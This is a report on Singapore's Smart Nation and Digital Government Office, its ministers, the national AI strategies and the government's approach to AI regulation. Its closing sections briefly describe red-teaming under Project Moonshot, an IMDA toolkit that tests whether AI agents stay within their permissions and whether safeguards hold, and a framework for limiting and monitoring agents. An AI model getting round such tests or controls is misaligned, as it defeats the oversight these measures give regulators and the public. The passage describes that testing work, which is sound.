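# Singapore's Smart Nation and Digital Government Office and the ministers behind its AI strategy

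## What the office was, who led it and where its work went

The Smart Nation and Digital Government Office (SNDGO) was the unit in Singapore's Prime Minister's Office that planned how the state would use digital technology. It opened on 1 May 2017 and coordinated the country's first National AI Strategy in 2019. In October 2023 the government moved its work into a larger body, the Smart Nation group, run by the ministry now called the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). Vivian Balakrishnan held the Smart Nation portfolio until May 2021, and Josephine Teo has held it since. For most of that time they shared authority over the office with a more senior colleague.

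Singapore has a British-style parliamentary government. Ministers sit in Parliament and set policy, while career civil servants run the ministries. Statutory boards do much of the practical work. These are public agencies that each have their own Act of Parliament and board of directors, and answer to a ministry. The Prime Minister's Office (PMO) houses units whose work cuts across ministries, such as national security coordination, population and climate change. The People's Action Party has governed since 1959, so the change of Smart Nation minister was a reshuffle within one party's Cabinet.

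### From programme office to SNDGO

Smart Nation is the national programme to use digital technology in government, the economy and daily life. Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong launched it in November 2014 and created a Smart Nation Programme Office in the Prime Minister's Office, led by Balakrishnan, to coordinate it. Government agencies already used information technology for tasks such as running public transport and planning land use. Tan (2014) reported in *Singapore sets up smart nation programme office* that Lee thought they could go much further if citizens, companies and government identified problems and built solutions together. The first project was Virtual Singapore, a three-dimensional map to which the public could add data such as traffic incidents. Lee also said that the government "cannot just be outsourcing everything" and needed in-house technical expertise.

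In October 2016 the government replaced its Infocomm Development Authority with two agencies. The Government Technology Agency (GovTech), a statutory board, builds and runs the government's digital services. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) regulates and promotes the digital and media industries. Both came under the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI), as MDDI was then called.

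Planning, meanwhile, was split among three bodies: the programme office, the Ministry of Finance's Digital Government Directorate and MCI's Government Technology Policy department. The programme office coordinated projects across agencies. GovTech's *Supplementary Information* (2017) lists two other roles for the programme office: overseeing shared technical foundations, and involving citizens and companies in the design of services. On 20 March 2017 the government announced that staff from all three bodies would form SNDGO. Under the plan in the Prime Minister's Office's *Formation of The Smart Nation and Digital Government Group* (2017), GovTech would also move from MCI to the PMO as the new office's implementing agency. SNDGO, the planning half, and GovTech were together named the Smart Nation and Digital Government Group (SNDGG).

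The change was officially meant to make the government "more integrated and responsive" in its digital strategy. The Head of Civil Service repeated this reason on SNDGO's second working day, in a speech that MDDI published as *Digital Government Exchange 2017* (2017). Neither statement mentions a project that had gone wrong because of poor coordination, so the case for the merger depends on its design, in which one office would write the plans and the agency that carried them out would be in the same group.

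That group had three tasks: to apply digital technology in areas of daily life, beginning with urban transport; to build systems that other agencies and companies could use, including a national digital identity and a network of sensors; and to modernise the public service's own technology. As part of the sensor plan, the Head of Civil Service spoke of turning all 110,000 of the country's lampposts into a wireless network. The same speech, given two years before Singapore had an AI strategy, included plans for GovTech's data scientists to explore machine learning for cybersecurity, public safety and more "anticipatory" public services.

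Individual agencies would "own and maintain the bulk of digital services", the Head of Civil Service said, because they knew their own fields. SNDGG influenced their work through shared systems, rules and people. By 2023, GovTech had more than 3,400 staff, set technology policy for the whole government and supplied technology officers to 60 per cent of agencies, according to its slides (GovTech, 2023). Each ministry had to draw up a digitalisation plan for itself and the agencies under it, and all 20 had submitted plans to use AI.

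### Four kinds of leader

Four people could claim to have led some part of this structure in 2017, and their posts were of different kinds.

A minister-in-charge has political responsibility for a programme or agency, often while also heading a ministry. Balakrishnan was Minister-in-charge of the Smart Nation Initiative, which made him its public advocate in Cabinet, but the staff who worked on it belonged to a group with its own line of supervision.

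A ministerial committee chaired by Deputy Prime Minister Teo Chee Hean was at the top of that line. Its deputy chairman was Yaacob Ibrahim, the Minister for Communications and Information, who also oversaw cybersecurity and IMDA. Balakrishnan was an ordinary member. Another member, Ong Ye Kung, was responsible for innovation in the public service.

Janil Puthucheary, a Minister of State (a rank below full minister), became Minister-in-charge of GovTech, the agency that built the government's digital services. He also had to align GovTech's strategy with IMDA's work on industry. He did not oversee SNDGO.

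The fourth post, permanent secretary of SNDGG, went to Ng Chee Khern, a civil servant. A permanent secretary is the most senior official in a ministry or group and runs it under its ministers. Ng stayed on as a permanent secretary at the Ministry of Defence and also chaired GovTech's board. Ng was the only one of the four with executive control over both planning and delivery.

At least three people can defensibly be said to have led SNDGO. Balakrishnan led the programme that the office served, Teo Chee Hean led the ministers who oversaw the office, and Ng ran it. Later Cabinet lists keep the first two roles separate. *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments (April 2021)* (Prime Minister's Office, 2021) lists the "Smart Nation and Digital Government Group" among Teo Chee Hean's responsibilities, next to national security, population and climate change, while the entry for the incoming Smart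 Nation minister is "Smart Nation and Cyber Security". Calling Balakrishnan the head of SNDGO is therefore shorthand that credits one minister with powers several people shared.

### Balakrishnan and Josephine Teo

Balakrishnan, an eye surgeon by training, held the Smart Nation post from November 2014 until 14 May 2021, always alongside another ministry. The first was Environment and Water Resources, which Balakrishnan led from May 2011 to September 2015, according to the Parliament of Singapore's *Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*. Balakrishnan moved to Foreign Affairs on 1 October 2015 and remains there. Chambers reported at the time, in *Smart Nation Minister now also Foreign Minister*, that Balakrishnan would keep the Smart Nation portfolio. Singapore's foreign minister was therefore also the minister for its digital programme for more than five years, a period that included the 2019 AI strategy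 and the TraceTogether contact-tracing system. Other ministers were responsible for regulating the digital industries throughout. GovTech's 2023 slides still show the Foreign Minister as a member of the committee over SNDGG, so Balakrishnan did not leave the field entirely in 2021.

Josephine Teo took over responsibility for Smart Nation on 15 May 2021, after three years as Minister for Manpower. On the same day Teo became Minister for Communications and Information and Minister-in-charge of the Cyber Security Agency. Since 2014 one minister had promoted Smart Nation while another ran the ministry that regulates telecommunications, media and data. Teo did both, two years before the government merged the organisations themselves. Teo was also Second Minister for Home Affairs, a deputy role in the ministry responsible for the police, from September 2017 to May 2025.

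Even so, Josephine Teo did not at first have formal charge of the group. When Lawrence Wong became prime minister in May 2024, the Prime Minister's Office's *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments (May 2024)* (2024) still placed the Smart Nation Group under Teo Chee Hean, by then a Senior Minister. Josephine Teo's role was "assisting and advising the PM on Smart Nation Strategy". Teo Chee Hean retired a year later, in the reshuffle announced in the Prime Minister's Office's *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments (May 2025)* (2025). The Parliament of Singapore's *Mrs Josephine Teo* dates her appointment as Minister-in-charge of Cybersecurity and Smart Nation Group from 23 May 2025, when those changes took effect. She had already held the Smart Nation programme for four years before taking charge of the organisation, though that entry can give the impression that her Smart Nation work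 began in 2025.

### The merger of 2023 and the new ministry

By 2023 the government had two centres of digital policy under largely the same leadership. SNDGG handled Smart Nation strategy and the government's own services. MCI handled the digital economy, digital inclusion, online regulation, cybersecurity and the rules for data and digital infrastructure. On 12 September 2023 staff learned that SNDGG would merge with these parts of MCI into an enlarged Smart Nation group. MDDI's *Smart Nation and Digital Government Group and MCI to merge* (2023) describes the new group as "part of the Prime Minister's Office and administered by MCI". MCI began administering it on 23 October. No minister changed post, and GovTech, IMDA and the other agencies kept their form.

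MCI and SNDGG had shared a permanent secretary, Joseph Leong, since 2022, according to the career notes in the Public Service Division's *Retirement and Appointment of Head of Civil Service and Permanent Secretaries Changes* (2026). The merger combined the staff below him as well. It brought the people who promote and build digital technology closer to those who write rules for it, which matters for AI because the same ministry now does both.

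On 8 July 2024 the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI) was renamed the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), a change that transferred no powers. Asked in Parliament about the new name, MDDI (2024) called it "a natural progression from our expanded work scope" and attributed it to the merger.

SNDGG's funding had already moved out of the PMO's budget, which covered it through the financial year 2023. The Ministry of Finance's *Head Q Ministry of Digital Development and Information* (2025) shows the Smart Nation Group and GovTech under MDDI's budget from the financial year 2024, which began in April 2024. For the year from April 2026, the Ministry of Finance's *The Revenue and Expenditure Estimates for the Financial Year 2026/2027* (2026) gives the Smart Nation Group, which handles strategy, an operating budget of S$111.44 million, up from S$75.03 million in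 the previous year's estimates. GovTech's operating budget is S$669.29 million, about six times as large.

### What remains of SNDGO

The merger notice covered SNDGG but did not name SNDGO, which is one reason it is hard to tell what became of the office. In April 2024, some months after the merger, the Singapore Government Directory's *Smart Nation and Digital Government Office* entry still placed it under the PMO, with an address in the Funan building on North Bridge Road. The directory's current *Ministry of Digital Development and Information* entry does not list SNDGO. It lists a Smart Nation Strategy Office, a National AI Group and a unit called Smart Nation Group – Digital Government. The directory's *Smart Nation Group* entry gives this last unit SNDGO's old address, including the same floor. The unit is almost certainly SNDGO's direct successor for digital government work, though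 SNDGO's wider planning role seems to have passed to more than one unit.

SNDGO no longer operates under that name, but it is less clear whether its successor still belongs to the PMO. An undated job notice, MDDI's *Asst Director (Strategy), SPR, SNDG*, describes the digital government unit as under the PMO and "administratively managed by" MDDI, much as the 2023 notice did. MDDI's *Assistant Director (Strategy), SPR, SNDG* (2026), a July 2026 notice for a similar job, places the unit simply under MDDI. A recruitment notice is weak evidence of a constitutional change, and the senior civil servant for Smart Nation still has a PMO title. It is safest to say that MDDI runs and pays for the group, which keeps a formal tie to the PMO.

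GovTech's position is clearer. The Singapore Government Directory's *Government Technology Agency* entry now calls it "a statutory board under the Ministry of Digital Development and Information", MDDI lists it among its agencies, and the budget papers also place it there. Some reference works still give the PMO as its parent, which was correct from May 2017 until around the time of the merger. The exact date of the transfer is less certain. The 2023 notice left the status of the statutory boards unchanged, and the first firm evidence of a move is the budget that took effect in April 2024.

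| Body | Dates | Parent | Minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Nation Programme Office | November 2014 to April 2017 | PMO | Vivian Balakrishnan |
| SNDGO (with GovTech: SNDGG) | May 2017 to October 2023; name in use until at least April 2024 | PMO | Smart Nation: Balakrishnan to 14 May 2021, then Josephine Teo. Committee chair: Teo Chee Hean |
| Smart Nation group | Since October 2023 | PMO, with MCI (MDDI from July 2024) as administrator | Teo Chee Hean for the group until May 2025; Josephine Teo since |
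| GovTech | Since October 2016 | MCI; PMO from May 2017; now MDDI | Janil Puthucheary from 2017 to May 2025; now Jasmin Lau |

### Who holds the posts in late 2026

Josephine Teo is the minister for MDDI and is also in charge of cybersecurity and the Smart Nation group, as her official title in Singapore International Cyber Week's *Guest of Honour* shows. She now has political responsibility for the ministry, the programme and the group, which no one person had while SNDGO existed.

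GovTech still has its own minister, Jasmin Lau. A former deputy secretary at the Ministry of Health, she joined MDDI as Minister of State in the May 2025 reshuffle, when Puthucheary left the ministry. In July 2026 Wong promoted her to Senior Minister of State at MDDI and made her Acting Minister for Manpower, both with effect from the 27th, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments* (2026). That announcement did not mention GovTech, but the Prime Minister's Office's biography, *Ms Jasmin LAU*, lists her as Minister-in-charge of GovTech alongside both new roles.

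In the civil service, Chng Kai Fong succeeded Leong on 1 April 2026. Chng had been second permanent secretary of SNDGG from 2021, before the merger. As of November 2026, MDDI lists Chng as permanent secretary of the ministry and as permanent secretary for Smart Nation and for cybersecurity, both in the PMO. Chng also chairs GovTech's board, as Ng did in 2017, and Goh Wei Boon is the agency's chief executive, according to GovTech's *Our team*. MDDI's senior management now includes a Government Chief AI Officer, He Ruimin. The National AI Council, which Wong has chaired since February 2026, ranks above all of them on AI policy.

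## What the national AI strategies commit the government to

Singapore published national AI strategies in 2019 and 2023, and an update to the second in May 2026. The three documents set out what ministers intend to do. They are not laws, and ministers can revise them.

The documents contain three kinds of figure, often side by side. A target is something the government has said it will reach, such as a number of trained workers. An activity is something it has done or paid for, such as opening a research centre. A result is a change in what people or organisations do or gain, such as a task that now takes half the time.

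### The 2019 strategy and its five projects

Heng Swee Keat, then Deputy Prime Minister and Minister for Finance, launched the first strategy on 13 November 2019. Balakrishnan presented it at a smart-city congress in Barcelona, according to MDDI's *Singapore Sets Sights To Be A Global Hub*. SNDGO had developed the strategy, according to Global Government Forum's *Singapore AI strategy signals launch of dedicated unit* (2019). SNDGO also housed the National AI Office, which would carry it out. The government created the office on 1 October 2019 to set the national AI agenda and bring researchers, companies and agencies together, according to MDDI's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Unveiled* (2019).

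The stated aim was for Singapore to lead in developing and deploying useful AI by 2030. The strategy's authors argued that the technology was often ready before organisations were, because processes and regulations had to change first. They therefore began with practical problems. Smart Nation Singapore's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* sets out five projects:

- **Freight:** companies would share data so that software could pool trucking jobs and trucks would carry paid loads in both directions. The government would first explore a data exchange for trips to and from the seaport.
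- **Municipal services:** a chatbot would ask residents for the details of a problem and send the report to the right agency. Agencies were receiving more than a million such reports a year.
- **Chronic disease:** AI would estimate each person's risk of complications from conditions such as diabetes. The first step was SELENA+, a system that checks photographs of the retina for three eye diseases.
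- **Education:** software would mark essays and adapt lessons to each pupil. Schools would pilot English marking in 2020 and adaptive mathematics lessons by 2022.
- **Border clearance:** all travellers, including first-time visitors, would pass through automated immigration checks.

Only the border clearance project had a numerical objective (100 per cent automation), and it had no deadline. The education project's dates were for pilot trials.

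Five "enablers" supported the projects: partnerships between researchers, industry and government; talent and education; systems for sharing data; a trusted environment for AI; and international collaboration. The government had already committed over S$500 million to AI research, innovation and enterprise under its research plan to 2020. It promised another S$200 million over five years for supercomputing and networks, to raise capacity from 1 petaflop (a thousand trillion calculations per second) to between 15 and 20. The government's May 2026 update lists one national supercomputer, ASPIRE 2A+, with a theoretical peak of 21.7 petaflops, which is above that target.

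Two years after the launch, three of the five projects had working products. MDDI's *Two New National AI Programmes Launched* (2021) reported that SELENA+ had been running in all 22 polyclinics (public primary-care clinics) since July 2021. The municipal chatbot, Kaki, took reports through WhatsApp and Telegram. The port operator PSA and a logistics association had introduced a shared booking platform and a system for managing container depots. For education and border clearance, the announcement said only that pilots were under way and on track.

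Most of these are activities rather than results. The figure of 120,000 patients a year for SELENA+ was a projection, and its accuracy of more than 90 per cent describes the tool, not the patients' health. In the same announcement, the government renamed the projects "programmes", added one for government and one for finance, and promised a further S$180 million for AI research. The announcement also included one figure closer to a result, the more than 2,000 job placements that JumpStart, a system that recommends jobs and training, had helped with. Some of those people would presumably have found work without it.

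### NAIS 2.0

Lawrence Wong launched the second strategy, NAIS 2.0, on 4 December 2023. MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) calls him Prime Minister at the launch, but he was then Deputy Prime Minister and Minister for Finance. MCI and the Smart Nation Group jointly announced the strategy in MDDI's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2 to uplift Singapore's social and economic potential* (2023), six weeks after the ministry began administering the group. SNDGO had handled the 2019 and 2021 announcements but is not named in this one. The merged group had evidently taken over the coordinating role.

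The strategy has two goals. "Excellence" means building strength in a few chosen areas of AI, and "empowerment" means helping people and businesses use the technology with confidence. Wong (2023), in *Launch of Singapore's Second National AI Strategy*, said Singapore needed to choose because it "cannot compete head-on in terms of size or fiscal resources". He said it might have an advantage in research on responsible AI, AI that needs less data and energy, and AI that reasons better and can explain its outputs.

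*Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023) differs from the 2019 strategy mainly in structure. It is built around ten enablers, the conditions that AI work depends on, and lists 15 actions for the following three to five years. The May 2026 update kept the ten enablers and gave each a new priority.

| Enabler | Actions in NAIS 2.0 (2023) | Priority since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 1. Attract company AI centres and explore sector-wide ones. 2. Support AI start-ups | Transform key sectors through AI Missions and spread AI use across industry |
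| Government | 3. Make the public service more productive | Embed AI more deeply in public services |
| Research | 4. Update national AI research plans | Build capabilities from basic to applied research |
| Talent | 5. Attract top AI creators. 6. Raise AI practitioners to 15,000 | Train people who combine AI skills with another field, while continuing both earlier actions |
| Capabilities | 7. Increase AI adoption by companies. 8. Train workers sector by sector | Spread AI skills across the workforce |
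| Placemaking (now Ecosystem Integration) | 9. Open a dedicated site for the AI community | Connect the AI community at home and abroad |
| Compute | 10. Significantly increase high-performance computing | Secure enough computing power within sustainability goals |
| Data | 11. Build data services and privacy technology. 12. Open government data for public-good uses | Open datasets that key sectors need, with safeguards |
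| Trusted Environment | 13. Keep regulation fit for purpose. 14. Raise AI security standards | Sustain governance and strengthen public confidence |
| Leader in Thought and Action | 15. Become an international partner on AI innovation and governance | Strengthen Singapore's role as a trusted hub for exchange |

These commitments vary in strength. Under action 12, for example, the government promised only to "assess the feasibility" of a data concierge, an office that would help AI developers find and obtain datasets. Only action 6 includes a number, as the official one-page summary, Smart Nation Singapore's *Harnessing AI for the public good*, shows.

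The government's target is 15,000 AI practitioners, the data scientists and engineers who build and run AI systems. Wong said this would more than triple the existing number. The 2026 update describes the increase as a five-year effort, which implies a deadline around the end of 2028. It reports "good momentum" and lists training schemes but gives no current count, so readers cannot tell whether the government is on course.

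Under other actions, more than 70 companies have set up AI centres in Singapore. The government had promised to explore sector-wide centres, and these now exist for manufacturing and the built environment. The manufacturing centre has supported close to 30 firms. For action 9, the government piloted Lorong AI, a co-working space that hosted over 150 events in its first year, and now plans a larger AI park called Kampong AI.

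### The National AI Council and the 2026 update

Wong announced the National AI Council in his Budget speech on 12 February 2026. Mothership's *S'pore to establish National AI Council, to be chaired by PM Wong* (2026) names six members besides Wong: Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong, Josephine Teo and the ministers then responsible for health (Ong Ye Kung), manpower (Tan See Leng), national development (Chee Hong Tat) and transport (Jeffrey Siow). The council directs the national strategy, commissions AI projects in priority sectors and can "unlock regulations and resources" for them.

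Teo is therefore one of seven ministers on the council that sets the direction, while her ministry does much of the work. She announced the May update, wrote its foreword and said that its purpose was to support the council. MDDI also presents the main programme for companies and workers as its own. The council has an advantage over the old National AI Office, which sat inside SNDGO and had to persuade other ministries to take part, because the ministers for health and transport now sit on the council that approves projects in their sectors.

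Teo (2026), in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026*, called the update "a 'double-click' rather than a system reboot". NAIS 2.0 remains the basis of policy. The largest addition is a set of four national AI Missions, which aim to transform whole sectors that together produce about 40 per cent of Singapore's GDP:

- **Advanced manufacturing:** faster product development and better-run factories and supply chains.
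- **Financial services:** tools against financial crime, and new systems for cross-border payments.
- **Connectivity:** higher capacity and smoother traffic at the airport, at the port and on land.
- **Healthcare:** support for diagnosis, the planning of resources and patients' management of their own health.

Each Mission is meant to start from "problem statements" specific enough to draw leading AI companies to Singapore to work on them. This revives, on a larger scale, the 2019 method of starting from a practical problem. The update sets no numerical target for any of the four Missions.

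The commitments with numbers attached are in the programmes for the wider economy. Under the National AI Impact Programme, the government will support 10,000 enterprises over three years to move from experimenting with AI to using it in daily operations. It will also help 100,000 workers become "AI bilingual", meaning skilled in their own profession and able to apply AI to it, starting with accountants and lawyers. This programme predates the update, as MDDI's *COS 2026* (2026) had presented it in March as part of NAIS 2.0. Companies can also claim enhanced tax relief on up to S$50,000 of AI spending a year for two tax years.

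The government has committed over S$1 billion to public AI research and talent from 2025 to 2030. The money will pay for new research centres in public institutes, applied AI engineering, scholarships and support for early-career researchers. The S$500 million in the 2019 strategy is not directly comparable because it also covered innovation and enterprise. AI Singapore, a national programme, has run much of Singapore's public AI research since 2017. In July 2026 the government appointed Christian Wolfrum, provost of Nanyang Technological University, to lead it, according to CNA's *NTU provost Christian Wolfrum appointed to lead Singapore's national AI programme* (2026).

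### An example: Changi Airport's Terminal 5

Aviation is the Mission project that Teo has described in most detail. Changi Airport is building a fifth terminal, which will let it handle about 50 million more passengers a year. The terminal is due to open in the mid-2030s, according to the Straits Times' *Work on sector-wide AI projects has begun, starting with aviation sector*.

Even with a new building, passengers will have to travel between distant gates, baggage will have to move across several terminals, and controllers will have to fit more take-offs and landings onto the runways. Teo said the airport would need a new air traffic management system that prioritises both safety and volume. AI could help by forecasting traffic and proposing a landing order.

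Teo said work had begun but did not name a lead agency, and left further detail to Siow, the transport minister. The Civil Aviation Authority of Singapore, a statutory board under Siow's ministry, handles air traffic control, so it would be the natural body to lead that part of the work.

Neither Teo's speech nor the update contains a measure of success. Her remark that there are "multiple constraints to doubling the flights that we serve" comes closest. The 50 million extra passengers are the terminal's planned capacity, and Changi could reach that number with little help from AI. A fairer test of the Mission would be how many more flights an hour controllers can handle than today without any loss of safety, or how much faster bags move between terminals.

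### Computing power and the US chip rules

Every Mission needs computing power, and Singapore depends on foreign companies for most of it. ASPIRE 2A+ runs on 320 Nvidia processors, and another machine, ASPIRE 2B, is due to enter service from 2026. Businesses mostly rent capacity from cloud providers. Amazon's cloud division plans to invest S$23.5 billion in its Singapore operations by 2028, and Microsoft plans to invest S$7 billion by 2029. The update cites these company plans as signs of progress. The government's own contribution includes the S$150 million Enterprise Compute Initiative, which Smart Nation Singapore's *National AI Strategy* describes as a way for companies to get AI tools, cloud computing and engineering help.

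Until recently, ministers spoke mainly about domestic limits on data centres. These need land and electricity, which are scarce in Singapore, and their emissions count against the country's climate commitments. The government plans a Digital Infrastructure Act that would raise sustainability standards for data centres.

On 16 November 2026 the United States added an external limit by announcing tighter controls meant to curb China's access to advanced chips. Exporters will need a US licence to send such chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil, according to CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls* (2026). The rule also covers re-exports and transfers within each country. MDDI and the Ministry of Energy, Trade and Industry said in a joint response that Singapore was studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

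Teo's stated aim is "trusted access" to AI infrastructure under the new rules, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* (2026). CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (2026) reports that Wong offered to help the United States check how advanced chips are used, and that he said Singapore could manage any impact because most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go on to other countries. That may explain why trade figures overstate Singapore's own demand, but the strategy depends on the smaller number of chips that stay, and those now need licences too. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reports that by 18 November the two governments had agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued access. How much the rules slow the compute plans will depend on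 how quickly, and on what terms, Washington grants licences.

### Targets, activities and results

The 2026 update contains dozens of figures. The table sorts the main ones.

| Figure | Kind | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 AI practitioners | Target | Size of the specialist workforce |
| 10,000 enterprises in three years | Target | Companies that receive support |
| 100,000 "AI bilingual" workers in three years | Target | Workers supported to gain AI skills |
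| Over S$1 billion, 2025 to 2030 | Activity | Money committed to research and talent |
| Over 70 company AI centres | Activity | Centres opened |
| Over 350 companies in the Enterprise Compute Initiative | Activity | Companies that have joined |
| 73,000 public officers using the AI assistant Pair each month | Result | Use, but not time saved or quality of work |
| AI adoption among small and medium-sized firms: 4.2% in 2023, 14.5% in 2024 | Result | Share of firms using AI |
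| Time to draft certain land-sale conditions: halved | Result | Speed of one task at one agency |

The rise in adoption is the most striking result, and adoption also rose among larger companies, from 44 to 62.5 per cent. But this is weak evidence for the strategy, because the increase came between 2023 and 2024, when generative AI was spreading quickly around the world and the National AI Impact Programme did not yet exist. The land-sale example is more convincing because it links a specific tool to a specific saving, although the government reported the figure itself.

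The update also cites outside rankings. Tortoise Media, a British news company, placed Singapore third in its 2025 Global AI Index, and Microsoft, a large investor in Singapore's AI infrastructure, placed it second for the spread of AI use. These rankings compare countries and do not measure whether the government has kept its promises.

The government is more cautious about the economic gains. In the update, it cites a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey and acknowledges that most businesses adopting AI are still experimenting and that few have seen company-wide returns. It also warns that a small group of companies, workers and countries could pull ahead of the rest. Its main measure for smaller firms is support for 10,000 enterprises. The success of that support will depend on how many of them still use AI profitably after it ends, which the target does not measure.

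## When the ministers say AI needs a law and when guidance will do

Singapore has no general law on AI. Ministers plan to address harms from the technology through laws written for other purposes, official guidance and an occasional narrow statute. During 2026, members of Parliament (MPs) from both the governing party and the opposition asked MDDI when binding rules would replace guidance. The ministry explained its reasoning but did not say what would prompt the change.

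### Four kinds of rule

| Kind | Who it applies to | If an organisation ignores it | Singapore example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | Any organisation that chooses to follow it | No penalty | Model AI Governance Framework |
| Sector guideline | Firms or professionals under one regulator | No fine, but the regulator may count it against a firm | Central bank's guidelines on AI risk |
| Targeted law | Anyone who does the specific thing it bans | Fine or prison | 2024 law on election deepfakes |
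| General AI law | Developers and users of AI across the economy | Fines or other legal penalties | None (the European Union's AI Act is the best-known foreign example) |

A sector guideline can be a step towards a binding rule. In a July 2026 reply to the MP Alex Yeo, MDDI (2026) said such guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but help regulators gather feedback for later policy. It cited the health ministry's updated guidelines on AI in healthcare and draft guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator.

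MAS issued the final version on 7 October 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that it covers all financial institutions and all AI technologies and takes effect a year later. MAS expects institutions to make clear who is accountable for AI risks and to manage those risks throughout a system's life, including when they buy the AI from other companies (Benicia Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, 2026). Ignoring an MAS guideline is not an offence, but MAS can take it into account when it judges how risky an institution is. A bank therefore has more reason to comply than a retailer has to follow a voluntary framework.

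Ordinary legislation backs up all of these and applies whether or not anyone used AI. In October 2025 the opposition MP Andre Low asked for the government's plan to regulate AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. MDDI (2025) replied that "broad legislation", such as the laws on personal data and broadcasting, already covered many of the risks.

### The ministry's argument

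The ministry has given its reasons across several replies. Put together, they run as follows:

1. Whether a use of AI needs regulation depends on how people deploy it, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures deal with that harm.
2. Existing laws already address many of the harms.
3. Standards for testing AI, and technical ways to control its risks, are still developing.
4. The government should therefore legislate only where existing measures fall short and it can design a suitable response.

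Few people would dispute the first point, but it does not tell a company whether its own product will be regulated. Yeo had quoted the May 2026 strategy update's promise to legislate "where necessary and effective" and asked for the "key risk factors or thresholds" that would justify regulating a high-risk use. The ministry gave him factors but no thresholds, such as a number of people affected, a sum of money or a type of decision. The European Union's law uses the type of decision, and lists recruitment software among its high-risk uses.

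The ministry's approach is more flexible because officials can respond to a new product without first fitting it into a list. It is also less predictable, and outsiders have no agreed point at which they can say the government should have acted.

#### Hiring tools

The ministry told Yeo that employers who use AI must still comply with the Workplace Fairness Act, which bans discrimination on grounds such as age, sex, race and disability. If an employer uses software to rank job applicants and the software marks down older people, the employer is still responsible.

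However, the same reply called the Act "upcoming". Parliament had passed it in January 2025, but it was not yet in force, so the claim that existing law covers the harm was not yet true for hiring. Nine months before the reply to Yeo, the ministry had already told Low that the Act was among the laws covering AI risks. When the Act takes effect, it will at first exempt employers with fewer than 25 workers.

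Applicants rejected by software may also struggle to gather evidence, because they may not know that software was involved and cannot see how it scored other people. Yeo had asked whether the ministry would require meaningful human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people, and gave employment as an example. In its answer, the ministry addressed the fairness of the decision but did not say whether a person must review it.

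#### Scams

The ministry's case is stronger on scams. Under the Online Criminal Harms Act of 2023, police can order online services to block suspected scam accounts or content. The power applies whether a person or a chatbot wrote the message, so AI creates no obvious legal loophole.

AI could still make the law less effective by letting scammers produce more messages, or more convincing ones, than police can deal with. The ministry's own test includes whether existing measures are "effective". In its reply, the ministry described the police power but gave no figures on how well it works against AI-enabled scams. The power also applies to the channels that scammers use, so a separate law would be needed to place duties on the companies whose models write the messages.

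#### Election deepfakes

The government found a gap in the law on election deepfakes, even though Singapore already had a law against online falsehoods. Parliament passed the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act in October 2024, ahead of the 2025 general election. The Act bans people from publishing realistic digitally made or altered content during an election period if it shows candidates saying or doing things they did not say or do.

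This is the clearest example of the ministry's fourth point. The harm was specific, the period was short and officials could describe the banned content in a sentence. Other AI harms, such as hidden bias in a hiring tool, are harder to define, so the government will rarely legislate if it waits for cases this well defined.

### What AI Verify tests

In February 2026 the MP Cai Yinzhou asked whether IMDA would require content filters and digital watermarks for high-risk AI tools. Indonesia and Malaysia had recently blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot. MDDI (2026) answered that testing standards and technical solutions were "still developing" and that it would update its policies as they matured. Cai also asked how the ministry would audit AI models for compliance with the Model AI Governance Framework. The ministry cited the framework and AI Verify but described no audit.

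AI Verify is a testing framework with free software that companies can run on their own systems. For a conventional model, such as one that scores loan applications, the software tests whether error rates differ between groups of people, whether small changes to the input alter the result, and which inputs influenced the result most. Companies assess matters such as accountability and human oversight by checking their own procedures and documents.

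Generative AI, which produces text or images, needs different tests because its answers vary. In *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at HLP (AI)*, Teo (2025) said that an extension called Project Moonshot combines benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. It tests for problems such as hallucination, when a model states something false as fact.

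AI Verify has no pass mark. A company can run the tests, get a poor result and release its product anyway, unless a law prevents it.

The government has since added tests for AI agents in a starter kit that IMDA launched on 14 October 2026 (Kenny Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). Testers use it to check whether an agent reached the right outcome, which tools it used, what information it accessed, what it decided along the way, whether it stayed within its permissions and whether the safeguards work. More than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, contributed to the kit, along with government agencies and the Singapore AI Safety Institute. On the same day IMDA named the first five companies accredited to test AI systems for others.

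In April 2026, IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, the government's business development agency, also proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026).

Because of this work, immature testing becomes a weaker reason to delay legislation each year. That reason has always applied to some rules more than others. A law requiring chatbots to be "robust" would need an agreed way to measure robustness, but a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, to have a person approve certain decisions or to report a serious incident would not. The election law did not depend on testing any model either.

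### The framework for AI agents and Sylvia Lim's question

IMDA extended the Model AI Governance Framework to agents in January 2026. It built on a version for conventional AI from 2020, and an edition on generative AI had followed in 2024. The edition on agents contains four main recommendations:

- **Limit the risks in advance.** Organisations should choose suitable tasks and restrict the tools and data that an agent can reach.
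- **Keep people accountable.** They should assign responsibility for the agent and decide which actions need human approval.
- **Use technical controls.** They should test agents before release and monitor them afterwards.
- **Inform users.** People should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and what data it can see.

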